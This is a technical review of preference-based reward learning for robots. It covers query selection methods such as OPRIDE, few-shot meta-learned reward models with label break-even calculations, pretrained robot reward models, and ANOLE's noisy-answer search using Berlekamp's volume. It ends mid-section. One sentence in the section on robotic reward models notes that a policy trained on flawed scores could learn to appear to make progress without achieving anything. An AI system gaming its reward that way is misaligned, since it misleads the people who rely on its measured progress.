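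How queries were scored also mattered. Information gain was the only score that let all five methods do at least about as well as they did with random queries. Dropout did slightly worse, but the difference was within the range of chance. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did no better than random when queries were scored by disagreement or entropy. Disagreement was second best overall and entropy was worst. These results favour information gain more clearly than the 2023 results did, though Shin and colleagues estimated it from either seven networks or dropout.

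When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train policies, all five methods produced about equally good policies, despite their differences in prediction. These policies matched or came slightly below policies trained on the true reward. On most tasks, a policy trained with zero reward did worse, so the recordings alone don't explain the result. Even the weaker reward models seem to have been good enough for these tasks.

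Zhou and Biyik also tested the methods with answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. No method predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. They didn't test the method with answers from one person.

For camera images, Zhou and Biyik used ResNet18, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, to reduce each segment to 512 numbers. A segment of ten small colour images contains 211,680 numbers, far too many for the filter, whose computation grows with the cube of its input size. They adjusted the network using 150 labelled pairs and then froze it, so the filter updated only the layers that turn the network's output into a reward. On three tasks, PreferenceEKF performed about as well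 as an ensemble. Choosing queries helped on average, but the effect varied by task.

### Asking about what affects the policy

All of these scores measure uncertainty about the reward or the answer, but some of that uncertainty makes no difference to what the agent should do. Suppose the grid robot doesn't know whether each of two dead ends is worth −1 or +1, but knows that the route to the goal is worth much more. An algorithm that picks queries to learn as much as possible about the reward might ask for a comparison of the two dead ends, although the robot should avoid both. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue for choosing queries by their effect on the policy.

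Their method, which appeared in April 2026, also learns from recordings. It trains two reward models on the answers so far and then a value function for each one. It asks about the pair of segments with the highest score

|[V₁(A) − V₂(A)] − [V₁(B) − V₂(B)]|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions. Suppose V₁ gives A 8 and B 5, while V₂ gives A 4 and B 6. The score is |4 − (−1)| = 5, because the two functions favour different segments by wide margins. If V₁ gave A 9 and B 8, and V₂ gave A 5 and B 4, the score would be 0. The two functions would still differ about the overall level, but they would agree that A is better by 1.

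A state's value is calculated assuming that the agent will mostly choose well later on, so an uncertain reward has a large effect on the values of earlier states if a good policy would collect it many times, but little effect if the policy would avoid it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World robot-arm tasks with only ten queries. The table compares it with selecting queries at random and by reward disagreement. All three versions guarded against overrated rewards in the same way, by giving future rewards less weight where the value estimates varied most.

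| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Value differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 72 | 79 | 93 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77 | 67 | 78 |
| Closing a door | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| Closing a tap | 59 | 49 | 73 |
| Inserting a peg | 14 | 10 | 79 |
| Reaching | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Sweeping | 29 | 18 | 79 |
| Average | 58 | 57 | 83 |

Choosing queries by disagreement did no better on average than choosing them at random, while choosing them by value differences did much better. About two-thirds of the total gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. In sweeping, the agent scored 29 after ten random queries, the same as a policy trained with a reward of zero for every move, so the queries apparently taught it nothing useful. In the reaching and button-pressing tasks, random queries did nearly as well as those chosen by value differences.

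Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE on five Atari games with image input, with real people answering 50 queries each per game. OPRIDE scored highest in every game. In Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 126 for a method based on disagreement. But the methods differed in more than query selection, and the test included no version of OPRIDE with random queries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

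Choosing queries by value takes more computation because the algorithm has to train value functions before picking each query. By the tenth query, this training takes 100,000 steps. Sharing most of the network between the reward models kept the total time, including training the final policy, to about an hour per task. A person answering the queries would still have to wait between them.

### The pool and the query budget

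Much of OPRIDE's advantage may come from the contents of the pool, where useful pairs are rare and an algorithm that can find them does much better. Only 5% of the pool's recorded runs came from a controller designed for the task. In the rest, the robot took random actions most of the time. If an algorithm draws pairs at random, only about one in ten will include a segment from the better runs.

Random queries do better when most pairs in the pool are informative. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) trained a simulated running robot for two teachers with conflicting wishes, one for speed and the other for saving energy. The method draws pairs at random from an exploration period like PEBBLE's, in which the robot tries to reach varied states. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger gave consistently but only slightly higher returns.

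Segment length mattered more than the choice of pairs. With 300 queries per teacher, Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. The robot learned faster at first with the shorter segments, but its progress levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. With 50-step segments, it kept improving and overtook those results. Longer clips may take longer to watch, but the extra time can be small. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as quickly as single states, and the clips were much more useful for training.

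Adikari and colleagues tested selection on only one task, with five runs, and chose pairs by entropy, the weakest of the three scores in Zhou and Biyik's tests. Their results are therefore weak evidence against selection in general, but they suggest that a designer with a varied pool should try longer segments before adding a complicated selection method.

Careful selection also needs a large enough pool of queries to choose from. In a small study by Shin and colleagues, six people each answered 100 random queries about the medium maze. Shin and colleagues then trained reward models on 15 of each person's answers, chosen either at random or by disagreement. Random selection gave an average return of 119.8, disagreement gave 117.3, and the true reward gave 134.6. When they combined everyone's answers into a pool of 600, the two methods performed equally well. They attribute the result to the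 size of the pools, since disagreement had done better in the same maze when it could choose from the whole dataset.

Selection helps less when the algorithm has too few answers to estimate its uncertainty, or when the budget is large enough for random queries to cover what matters. Shin and colleagues varied how many random queries they used to train the running robot's reward models before selection began. Selecting by disagreement had the largest advantage after 50 initial queries. They think that 25 were too few to train a useful ensemble, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without selection. Zhou and Biyik's image tasks needed 150 labels before the first chosen query, more than twice the entire budget of their main tests.

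## Can practice on earlier tasks reduce the queries a new task needs?

The methods described so far start each task with an untrained reward model, even if the robot has already learned a similar task. But answers to queries about opening windows and drawers probably contain much of the information needed to teach a robot arm to open a door, such as that the hand must first reach the handle. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, therefore trained the reward model on earlier tasks before asking about a new one. They argued that choosing queries carefully had, in practice, reduced the number needed only slightly compared with choosing them at random, and that data from other tasks could reduce it much more.

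Their approach is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new task from the same family needs little data. This family is called the task distribution.

### Learning a good starting point

Hejna and Sadigh used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), an algorithm that searches for starting weights from which a few training steps produce a good model of a new task. It alternates between two updates. Let ψ be the starting weights and L the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley–Terry model. The inner update adapts a temporary copy of the weights to the answers on one earlier task, i:

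ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, answers on task i).

The outer update changes the starting weights so that the adapted copies make better predictions:

new ψ = ψ − β ∇[L(ψ₁, answers on task 1) + L(ψ₂, answers on task 2) + …].

Here α and β are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to ψ. The outer gradient therefore accounts for how changing the starting point would change the result of the inner update. In the experiments, each outer update used four tasks, with 32 answers for adapting each copy and 32 for testing it. The algorithm also learned the inner step size.

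Suppose a grid robot's reward has only two parameters: e, the reward for each step east, and m, the reward for each muddy step. A step west earns −e. One earlier owner wanted the robot to go east and another wanted it to go west, but both disliked mud. Both parameters start at 0, and both step sizes are 1. Each owner prefers a path that goes one step further in the direction they want and crosses one fewer muddy cell than the alternative.

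1. The model gives each owner's choice a probability of 0.5. The inner update for the first owner changes the copy's weights to e = 0.5 and m = −0.5.
2. The inner update for the second owner gives e = −0.5 and m = −0.5.
3. Each adapted copy now puts the preferred path ahead by 1, so its predicted probability is 0.73 and the remaining error is 0.27.
4. The outer update works backwards from these errors. In this example, it halves each correction, because a better starting point would also have made the inner step smaller. The first owner's answers change the starting weights by +0.13 for e and −0.13 for m, and the second owner's by −0.13 for both.
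5. The changes to e cancel, while the changes to m add up. The new starting weights are e = 0 and m = −0.27.

If the algorithm repeats these steps, m keeps falling and e stays at zero. Suppose training stops at m = −2. A new owner then prefers a path that goes one step further west than an equally muddy alternative. One inner update gives e = −0.5 and leaves m at −2, so the robot will go west and avoid mud, although this owner has never answered a question about mud. Without the earlier training, the same answer would have given e = −0.5 and m = 0.

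Training on both owners' answers at once, without an inner update, would also have made m negative and left e at zero. With a neural network, the two procedures can give different results, because many sets of weights may predict the combined answers about equally well, but a few training steps can improve some of them much more than others. MAML searches for the ones that improve most.

### Resetting the reward model after each session

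On a new task, the algorithm pauses every 5,000 environment steps to ask 8 to 20 queries. It then resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and refits it to all the answers collected so far, using up to 40 gradient steps. If the model still predicts fewer than 95% of the answers correctly, the algorithm continues with an ordinary optimiser. Between query sessions, the robot practises with the same reinforcement learning method that PEBBLE uses.

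The reset is needed because MAML optimises the pretrained weights for a few training steps that start from those weights. Suppose the grid robot starts beside a wall and has to go east to get around it. The first session's answers might raise e to +2, even though the goal is in the west. If training continued from there, it would have to undo that change before the robot could learn from later answers to go west. Starting again from e = 0 lets the early and late answers count equally. The algorithm keeps every answer, so the reset loses no information.

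Hejna and Sadigh tested a version that started from the pretrained weights but never reset to them. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. This version also used a standard optimiser instead of MAML's learned step sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its shortfall against the full method came from the missing reset.

### Results in simulation

In their main experiment, Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on 10 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested it on six others, with five runs per task and a simulated teacher. They set each query budget at a twentieth of the largest that *PEBBLE* had used for that task.

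The robot reached a success rate of nearly 100% on almost all the new tasks. On every task except pressing a button, it eventually did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE didn't learn a useful policy with the same small query budgets, but it did about as well as Hejna and Sadigh's method when they gave it 20 times as many queries.

Their own query budgets may also have been larger than necessary. Halving the number of queries barely changed the results for closing a window, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement clearly helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference in others.

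The method also worked for a two-legged robot that had to run at a particular speed. The 10 earlier tasks had target speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, and the new target was 1.5. The robot learned to run at the new speed after about 100 queries, while PEBBLE was still far from it after 1,000. However, the earlier targets included 1.25 and 1.75, so the reward model only had to interpolate between familiar tasks. The version without the reset did almost as well on this task.

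### Results on a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a Franka Panda robot arm. The arm had to move its hand, or push a block, to a goal position that it could learn only from the preference answers. A simulated teacher answered the queries, with a budget of 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The table shows the average final distance from the goal in metres.

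| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 |

The few-shot method got closer to the goal in all four cases. But Hejna and Sadigh defined success as stopping within 0.025 metres of the goal when reaching and 0.05 metres when pushing, and none of the average distances was that small. The results for the first pushing goal also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.175 metres, and each pushing result came from only two training runs.

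### Counting the labels from earlier tasks

The factor of 20 covers only the queries about the new task. For the Meta-World experiment, Hejna and Sadigh created 25 variations of each of the 10 earlier tasks, for example with different object positions, and labelled 6,000 pairs of segments for each variation. That makes

10 × 25 × 6,000 = 1,500,000 labels.

On the six new tasks, the method that first practiced on earlier tasks needed 4,900 labels, a twentieth of the 98,000 that PEBBLE needed. If the labels from those earlier tasks are counted, it used about 15 times as many as PEBBLE.

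The earlier labels can serve any number of new tasks, so the method saves labels overall once there are enough of them. The break-even number is

new tasks needed = pretraining labels / (old cost per task − new cost per task).

| New task | PEBBLE | Few-shot method | Saving | Break-even number of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Closing a door | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 395 |
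| Unlocking a door | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Opening a drawer | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 32 |
| Average | 16,333 | 817 | 15,517 | 97 |

The PEBBLE column follows the appendix, which multiplies each of the new budgets by 20. Elsewhere, the paper gives PEBBLE's drawer budget as 25,000, which would lower the average break-even number from 97 to 92. Making the few-shot method more efficient on new tasks would also barely change the break-even number, because even if new tasks needed no labels, it would take 92 of them to make up for the labels used in pretraining. Reducing the number of pretraining labels would help much more, but Hejna and Sadigh varied only the number of labels for the new tasks.

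The break-even number also depends on which method few-shot learning is compared with. The more recent UBP2 used 500 labels for closing a door or a window and 5,000 for opening a drawer. Compared with UBP2, few-shot learning saves only 300 labels on each closing task and 4,000 on the drawer task, so the break-even numbers rise to 5,000 and 375. This comparison is rough because UBP2 didn't reach the same success rates, but it suggests that much of the factor of 20 comes from how many labels PEBBLE used in 2021.

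The earlier labels also came from a simulated teacher. If people had to provide them at three to five seconds each, 1.5 million labels would take between 1,250 and 2,080 hours. The method therefore makes most sense when labels for earlier tasks already exist or can be generated without human labeling. A designer who has recorded rewards for those tasks can generate labels by comparing total rewards. If only a trained policy is available for each task, the designer can label the task's own policy as better than the policies for other tasks, though these labels give little information about the difference between two good attempts.

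### Tasks outside the distribution

The method assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions and differ only in their rewards and, in some cases, in how objects respond. It also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Pretraining helps because it builds in what the earlier tasks had in common, so it can mislead the robot if the new task differs in those respects.

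Training on earlier tasks can make the result worse than starting afresh, which is called negative transfer. Suppose the two-parameter robot starts with m = −2 and its new owner is a child who likes mud. With a step size of 1, the robot needs three updates to make m positive, instead of the one it would need if m started at zero. Hejna and Sadigh expect negative transfer on tasks far outside the distribution, where they think training a new reward model would work better than adapting the old one. They saw a milder form in a trial with a human user, in which the pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp a door's handle although pushing the door would have closed it.

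A new task can also combine parts of earlier ones. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. The new task is to pick up and place an object without a wall, so the model has to separate the effect of the wall from the rest. Giving the model the reasons for preferences made no meaningful difference to its accuracy on the training tasks, but helped it transfer to the new one. High accuracy on earlier tasks is therefore not enough to show that a reward model will transfer.

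### Starting from fewer labels

More recently, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with much less earlier data in *PrefO2O*. They reran few-shot preference learning with 100 human labels for each of three earlier tasks and another 100 for the new task, and the method performed poorly throughout. They attribute this to the small number of earlier labels. They put the number in the original study at roughly 10,000, but that study's appendix gives 1.5 million, which is 5,000 times their 300. Their result shows that 300 earlier labels are too few for this method, but not how many would be enough.

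Their own method, published in October 2026, uses the same earlier labels and requires no queries about the new task. A network converts each pair of segments into a list of numbers that describes how the two differ, and it is trained to give similar lists to pairs from different tasks if people judged them for similar reasons. The method then matches pairs from the new task to pairs from the earlier tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to uncertain matches. In one case, it matched two attempts at sweeping with two attempts at closing a window, because in both pairs the better attempt approached the object more efficiently. An older method, *PEARL* (2023), also copied labels between tasks, but it matched the raw movements.

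Wang and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks, where it matched or beat agents that learned from simulated answers about the new task. Results fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier tasks involved a different robot. After transfer to a real arm, the policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and placed objects in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. The pretrained reward model mainly sped up early learning, and in several tasks a version without it caught up later.

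However, no method can infer a new owner's goal without any information about it. If one owner wants a drawer open and another wants it closed, a method that asks neither will give both the same reward function. This approach can work only when the new preferences follow from the old ones. Wang and colleagues say that tasks with entirely new kinds of preference remain an open problem.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the reward model for each new task. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to read a pair of recorded runs and a label for which was better, then predict the reward of any action in that task. They trained it on reaching tasks with 45 target positions, using 5,000 labelled pairs for each, and tested it on five new targets. With at most three recorded runs from the new task,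 the resulting policies did considerably better than an agent trained from scratch on the true reward for 1,000 episodes.

Dong and colleagues describe this as spreading a comparable labelling budget over many tasks, but pretraining took 225,000 labels. If learning a single reaching task from scratch took 1,000 labels, the method would have to be used on 225 new tasks to save as many labels as pretraining used. The tasks were also more alike than Hejna and Sadigh's, since only the target's position changed. According to the appendix, the agent could observe that position, which would leave little to learn from the preference answers.

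### Pretrained reward models for many robots

Since 2025, robotics researchers have increasingly trained one reward model for many tasks, using videos and written instructions. A new task then needs a description, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and perhaps some more labels. *VLP* (2025) trains a model to predict preferences between videos for a given instruction, and reports that the model works on tasks and instructions outside its training data. The model makes more mistakes when the instruction is vague or the goal is hard to put into words, as in complex assembly.

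Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used this approach on a much larger scale, with over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They generated comparisons automatically in three ways:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task is better than a video of a different one.
- A video that runs forwards is better than one in which the robot's progress partly reverses.

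Their model learns from these comparisons and also estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. They tested it on recordings from new settings, some with robots that weren't in the training data. They measured rank agreement, which is 1 if the model puts all failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. A model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

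They also fine-tuned the model on about 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections. Its rank agreement on that data rose from 0.44 to 0.80, whereas a general vision-language model fine-tuned on the same recordings reached only 0.10. This is strong evidence that the pretraining itself helped. On a real arm, the pretrained reward raised the success rate in one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, without any preference answers about that task. People still had to reset the scene between attempts, and the query count doesn't include the work of making the original recordings.

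Fine-tuning on a small number of preferences can also damage a pretrained reward. *FLoRA* (2025) adapts a robot's reward to a preferred style of movement with a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. With earlier methods, the reward model learned the style but became much worse on the original task. FLoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The reset in few-shot preference learning has a similar purpose, but it only limits how far the weights can move in 40 steps.

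*CLIFT* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate several ways of scoring a robot's behaviour, and a small set of human preferences to choose which to use. It then trains one reward model on data from all the tasks, so answers about what makes a good grasp in one task can improve the reward in others without a separate pretraining stage.

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced preference queries with progress labels for tasks that last several minutes. Annotators mark when each part of a task ends and when something goes wrong. If the robot drops a screw, for example, it loses credit for inserting that screw but not for the parts it has already attached. Cao and colleagues pretrained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to five long ones using 15 labelled recordings for each.

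The adapted model estimated progress more accurately than the others Cao and colleagues tested. In two assembly tasks lasting three to five minutes, it did better with 15 recordings than the other models did with 100. The model also did better with pretraining than without it, whether it had 15 recordings or 100. In a separate test, annotators took an average of 1.5 minutes to label each minute of video, so labelling 15 recordings of these assembly tasks would take roughly one to two hours. These results show that practice on short tasks can help with longer ones, but a progress label contains more information than a preference answer, so the number of recordings isn't comparable with a query budget.

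These models still make errors that matter when a robot trains on their scores. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked complete attempts well enough to be used for selecting or filtering recordings. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than what the robot had achieved. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. A policy trained on such scores could learn to appear to make progress without achieving anything. A few preference queries about the new task might reveal the problem if the pairs include attempts that look good but fail.

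## Can ten noisy answers identify a new task?

Few-shot preference learning refits a reward model to the new answers and must then train a policy on it. A second form of meta-learning does nearly all of the training beforehand. It produces one policy that can perform a whole family of tasks. The policy takes as input a short list of numbers, called a task code, that specifies which task to perform. For the grid robot, the code could be the coordinates of the goal cell. For a new owner, the method keeps the policy fixed and uses the queries only to find the right code.

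*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of this kind called ANOLE. The researchers allowed it ten queries about each new task and tested it with a simulated teacher that got 20% of the answers wrong.

### Task codes and the preference predictor

During training, ANOLE gives each task a code of five numbers. A single policy network handles all the tasks and receives the code as input alongside the state. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards adjusts the policy and the codes together, so tasks that require different behaviour get different codes. The algorithm stores each code as a narrow Gaussian distribution instead of a single point, so the policy also trains on codes close to those of the training tasks.

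A second network, the preference predictor, learns to predict which of two segments the teacher for each task would prefer. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with segment scores that depend on the code z. Its training labels come from the true rewards of the training tasks.

Once the predictor is trained, every answer about a new task is a test of the possible codes. If the teacher chooses A but the predictor, given code z, expected B, the answer counts as a mismatch for z. The search has four steps:

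1. The algorithm draws a pool of candidate codes from the clouds of the training tasks.
2. It samples 100 pairs of segments from old recordings and shows the teacher the most useful pair.
3. It adds one mismatch to every candidate that predicted the other answer, then returns to step 2 until it has asked ten queries.
4. It gives the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

The mismatch count ignores how confident the predictor was. A prediction of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

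### A guessing game with wrong answers

The algorithm can't safely discard a candidate after one mismatch, because the answer or the prediction may be wrong. Ren and colleagues noticed that this problem is the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to identify it from yes-or-no answers, some of which may be wrong.

*Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces the game to the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi, who described it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam, who proposed a similar version in 1976. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. With at most one lie it takes 25, and with at most two it takes 29. Repeating each of the 20 questions until three answers agree could take 62 questions.

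In the game, a question can ask whether the object belongs to any chosen subset. A preference query also tests a subset, because the predictor divides the candidate task codes into those that favour A and those that favour B. But the recorded segments limit which subsets a query can test, and the 100 sampled pairs may not include one that divides the candidates well.

### Berlekamp's volume

To choose good questions, the algorithm needs to measure how much uncertainty remains, including uncertainty about which answers are wrong. Ren and colleagues used a measure that Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in 1968 for communication over noisy lines.

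Suppose that r queries remain and that candidate z can have at most a more mismatches before it exceeds the permitted number of errors. The volume of z is the number of ways in which the remaining errors could occur if z were the right code:

v(r, a) = C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, a).

Here C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the r answers are wrong. The volume is zero if z has already exceeded the limit. Berlekamp's volume is the sum over all candidates.

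With ten queries and up to two errors, each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. There is one way to have no errors, ten ways to have one, and 45 ways to have two.

A query divides the total volume between its two possible answers without changing the sum. The proof uses Pascal's rule, C(r, j) = C(r − 1, j) + C(r − 1, j − 1). Adding this up for j from 0 to a gives

v(r, a) = v(r − 1, a) + v(r − 1, a − 1).

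The first term on the right is the candidate's volume after an answer that it predicted, and the second is its volume after the other answer, which uses up one permitted error. Each candidate predicts exactly one of the two answers. Adding up all the candidates therefore gives

volume before the query = volume after answer A + volume after answer B.

This only works if the mismatch count a includes the latest answer. Ren and colleagues' printed definition uses the count from before that answer, which would give both possible answers to any query the same volume and make all queries look equally good. This appears to be a misprint, since their proof and Pelc's survey both use the updated count.

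The volumes left after the two answers have a fixed sum, so a query that leaves little after one answer leaves a lot after the other. The algorithm therefore chooses the query that minimizes the larger of the two volumes, which is the one that splits the total most evenly. The table shows this for the first query with 18 candidates, where the total volume is 18 × 56 = 1,008.

| Candidates that favour A and B | Volume after answer A | Volume after answer B |
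|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 504 | 504 |
| 10 and 8 | 540 | 468 |
| 12 and 6 | 612 | 396 |
| 18 and 0 | 828 | 180 |

After the first answer, dividing the volume evenly is different from dividing the candidates evenly. Suppose nine candidates have no mismatches and nine have one. After the next answer, eight queries will remain, and a candidate's volume will be 37 with no mismatches, 9 with one and 1 with two. A query might have five of the candidates with no mismatches on side A and four on side B. If the other nine candidates all favour A, the total volume will be 302 after answer A and 202 after answer B. If three of them favour A and six favour B, the totals will be 254 and 250, so the second query is better because it divides the volume more evenly. A method that ignored candidates with a mismatch would score the two queries equally.

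A mismatch affects the volume much as it would affect a posterior. If errors occur independently in 20% of answers, Bayes' rule gives a candidate that predicted the wrong answer a quarter of the weight of one that predicted the right answer. For the first query, the corresponding ratio of volumes is 10 to 46, or 0.22. The main difference comes at the third mismatch, when the volume drops to zero but a posterior would still give the candidate some probability.

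### How many candidates ten queries can separate

After the last query, every candidate with at most two mismatches has a volume of 1, and the rest have a volume of 0. To be certain of the right code, the questioner needs a final volume of 1. In the worst case, each answer leaves at least half of the volume, so ten queries can reduce it by a factor of at most 2^10 = 1,024. The number of candidates, M, must therefore satisfy

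56 M ≤ 1,024,

which allows at most 18. Without errors, each candidate would have a volume of 1 and the limit would be 1,024 candidates. Allowing for just two wrong answers reduces it by a factor of 56.

Ren and colleagues set the size of their pool with this formula, so it contained exactly 18 candidates. They used the same settings in all their experiments, including those without errors. The formula gives an upper limit but doesn't guarantee that a suitable series of questions exists. According to Pelc, ten questions are enough to identify one of 16 candidates despite two lies, if the questioner can ask about any subset. The questioner can even ask these ten questions in two batches, so a person would have to wait for the algorithm only once.

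The teacher in the experiments also often exceeds the limit of two errors. With a 20% error rate, it gives two wrong answers out of ten on average, but three or more in 32% of cases. Mistakes by the predictor count toward the same limit. By the general bound for noisy answers, ten answers at this error rate carry at most 2.8 bits, while picking one of 18 equally likely codes takes 4.2 bits. ANOLE therefore can't reliably identify the best of its 18 candidates, and its results depend on whether a nearby code is good enough.

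### Results with simulated teachers

Ren and colleagues used six benchmarks with simulated walking and running robots. Depending on the benchmark, the tasks differed in the robot's target speed, direction or location, or in whether it should go forwards or backwards. New tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Each result is an average of eight runs. The table shows the methods they compared.

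| Method | Choice of queries | How it finds the code |
|---|---|---|
| ANOLE | Divides the volume evenly | Fewest mismatches |
| Greedy search | Divides the candidates without mismatches evenly | Fewest mismatches |
| Random queries | Random | Fewest mismatches |
| PEARL | Random | A neural network reads the answers |
| PEARL with augmentation | Random | The same network, trained with 20% wrong answers |

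This PEARL is a meta-learning method from 2019, unrelated to the label-copying method of the same name. It normally infers the task from rewards, so Ren and colleagues adapted its network to take preference answers as input.

When 20% of answers were wrong, ANOLE clearly did better than greedy search and random queries. Greedy search is vulnerable to wrong answers because it can narrow 18 candidate codes to one in about five queries, and the chance that five answers are all correct is only 33%. After an early wrong answer, it stops choosing queries that would test the right code, even though that code could still win the final count.

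Without errors, greedy search did as well as ANOLE, but it fell further behind as Ren and colleagues raised the error rate to 30%. They also tested a teacher whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model and so occurred mainly on close comparisons. ANOLE, greedy search and random queries then performed about equally well, because most pairs were easy to judge and errors were rare. The volume rule's advantage therefore depends on careless mistakes that can affect even obvious comparisons. None of the baselines used a posterior with information gain, so the experiments don't show whether the volume rule is better than that older approach.

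How a method inferred the task also made a large difference. A mismatch count did better than either version of PEARL when all three used random queries. Ren and colleagues suggest that PEARL's network couldn't extract enough information about the task from answers with only two options.

More recent networks can learn to make such inferences, especially from more detailed answers. Dong and colleagues trained transformers to find an unknown goal in a grid room within 100 steps. In one version, each step came with an answer about which of two moves was better. Given these answers and recordings of good behaviour, the transformer matched a model that had received rewards and the best actions during training. But a single recording of 100 steps contains 100 such answers. The transformers generally did worse when the only answer was which of two whole runs was better.

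### Results with human answers

In a separate trial, a person viewed pairs of paths drawn on a flat map and chose the one that better matched a given direction. The trial had 20 runs of ten queries for each of three tasks, or 600 answers. The error rate was 6.2%, and ANOLE performed better than it had with the simulated teacher. If the errors were independent, three or more of ten answers would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so the limit of two errors was realistic here.

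However, the task was easier than expressing a preference. The screen showed the goal as an arrow and the robot's movement as a line, so the person didn't have to decide what they wanted or judge a robot's gait. The trial shows that ANOLE can work with human answers, but it doesn't show that the volume rule helped, because it didn't include greedy search or random queries.

### Why ten answers were enough

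The benchmarks require very little information about each new task. In two of them, the robot only has to learn whether to go forwards or backwards. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, even asking the same question ten times and taking a majority vote, with ties broken at random, would give the right direction 98% of the time.

The other benchmarks have many possible tasks, but similar tasks require similar behaviour, so a robot can score well without identifying the task exactly. If the 18 candidates represent random directions in a plane, the closest will be about 9.5 degrees from the desired direction on average. A robot that walks 9.5 degrees off course still makes 99% as much progress in the desired direction, and one that is 30 degrees off makes 87%. In a task such as peg insertion, however, a small error could mean complete failure.

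More varied tasks wouldn't necessarily require many more queries. Suppose tasks differ in three independent features with 18 values each. This gives 5,832 combinations, but with at most two errors, the minimum number of queries implied by the volume bound rises only from 10 for one feature to 21. With a constant error rate of 20%, the number of bits needed would triple, and so would the number of answers. It would probably be harder to train one policy that performs well on all the combinations and a predictor that can tell them apart.

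ANOLE also needs no further training once it has chosen a code, because its policy was already trained with every code in the pool. Hejna and Sadigh's gradient-based method needed about 100 queries to teach a simulated robot a new running speed, but the robot also had to learn how to run at that speed. If the new task requires behaviour that no code produces, ANOLE still returns the candidate with the fewest mismatches, and asking more questions can't improve the pool.

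The method also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If the floor becomes slippery, the right code may no longer produce the right movement. Ren and colleagues suggest combining ANOLE with a method that learns about such changes from experience. They also point out that a person may have trouble judging old recordings whose movements are no longer realistic.

Most of the learning happens before the first of the ten queries and uses the true rewards of the training tasks. Ren and colleagues tested whether the true rewards were essential by replacing them with rewards learned from simulated preference answers. ANOLE still clearly outperformed the PEARL methods, which had been trained on the true rewards. Preferences can therefore replace true rewards in the earlier training, but the ten queries don't include the answers this training requires.

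### Codes for different people

A code can also represent a person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that trains on preference answers from many users, grouped by user. A network takes several answers from one user and produces a probability distribution over codes. The reward model and the policy both take the code as an input. In one maze, some users want the robot to go to one goal and others want it to go to another. An ordinary reward model averages these preferences and gives an inaccurate reward. With codes, the reward model can represent both groups, and the policy can reach either goal.

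The method trains a single policy for all the codes. Preference answers don't determine how large the rewards should be, so one user's learned rewards may be much larger than another's and dominate the training. The method therefore replaces each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to other recorded states, which lies between 0 and 1. For a new user, the method picks a set of queries by information gain, favouring comparisons on which users tend to disagree.

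*Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing which language model should answer a user's request. The code represents how the user weighs cost against performance. The system collects preference answers only in an initial phase, because constant questions would annoy users.

### Codes without training tasks

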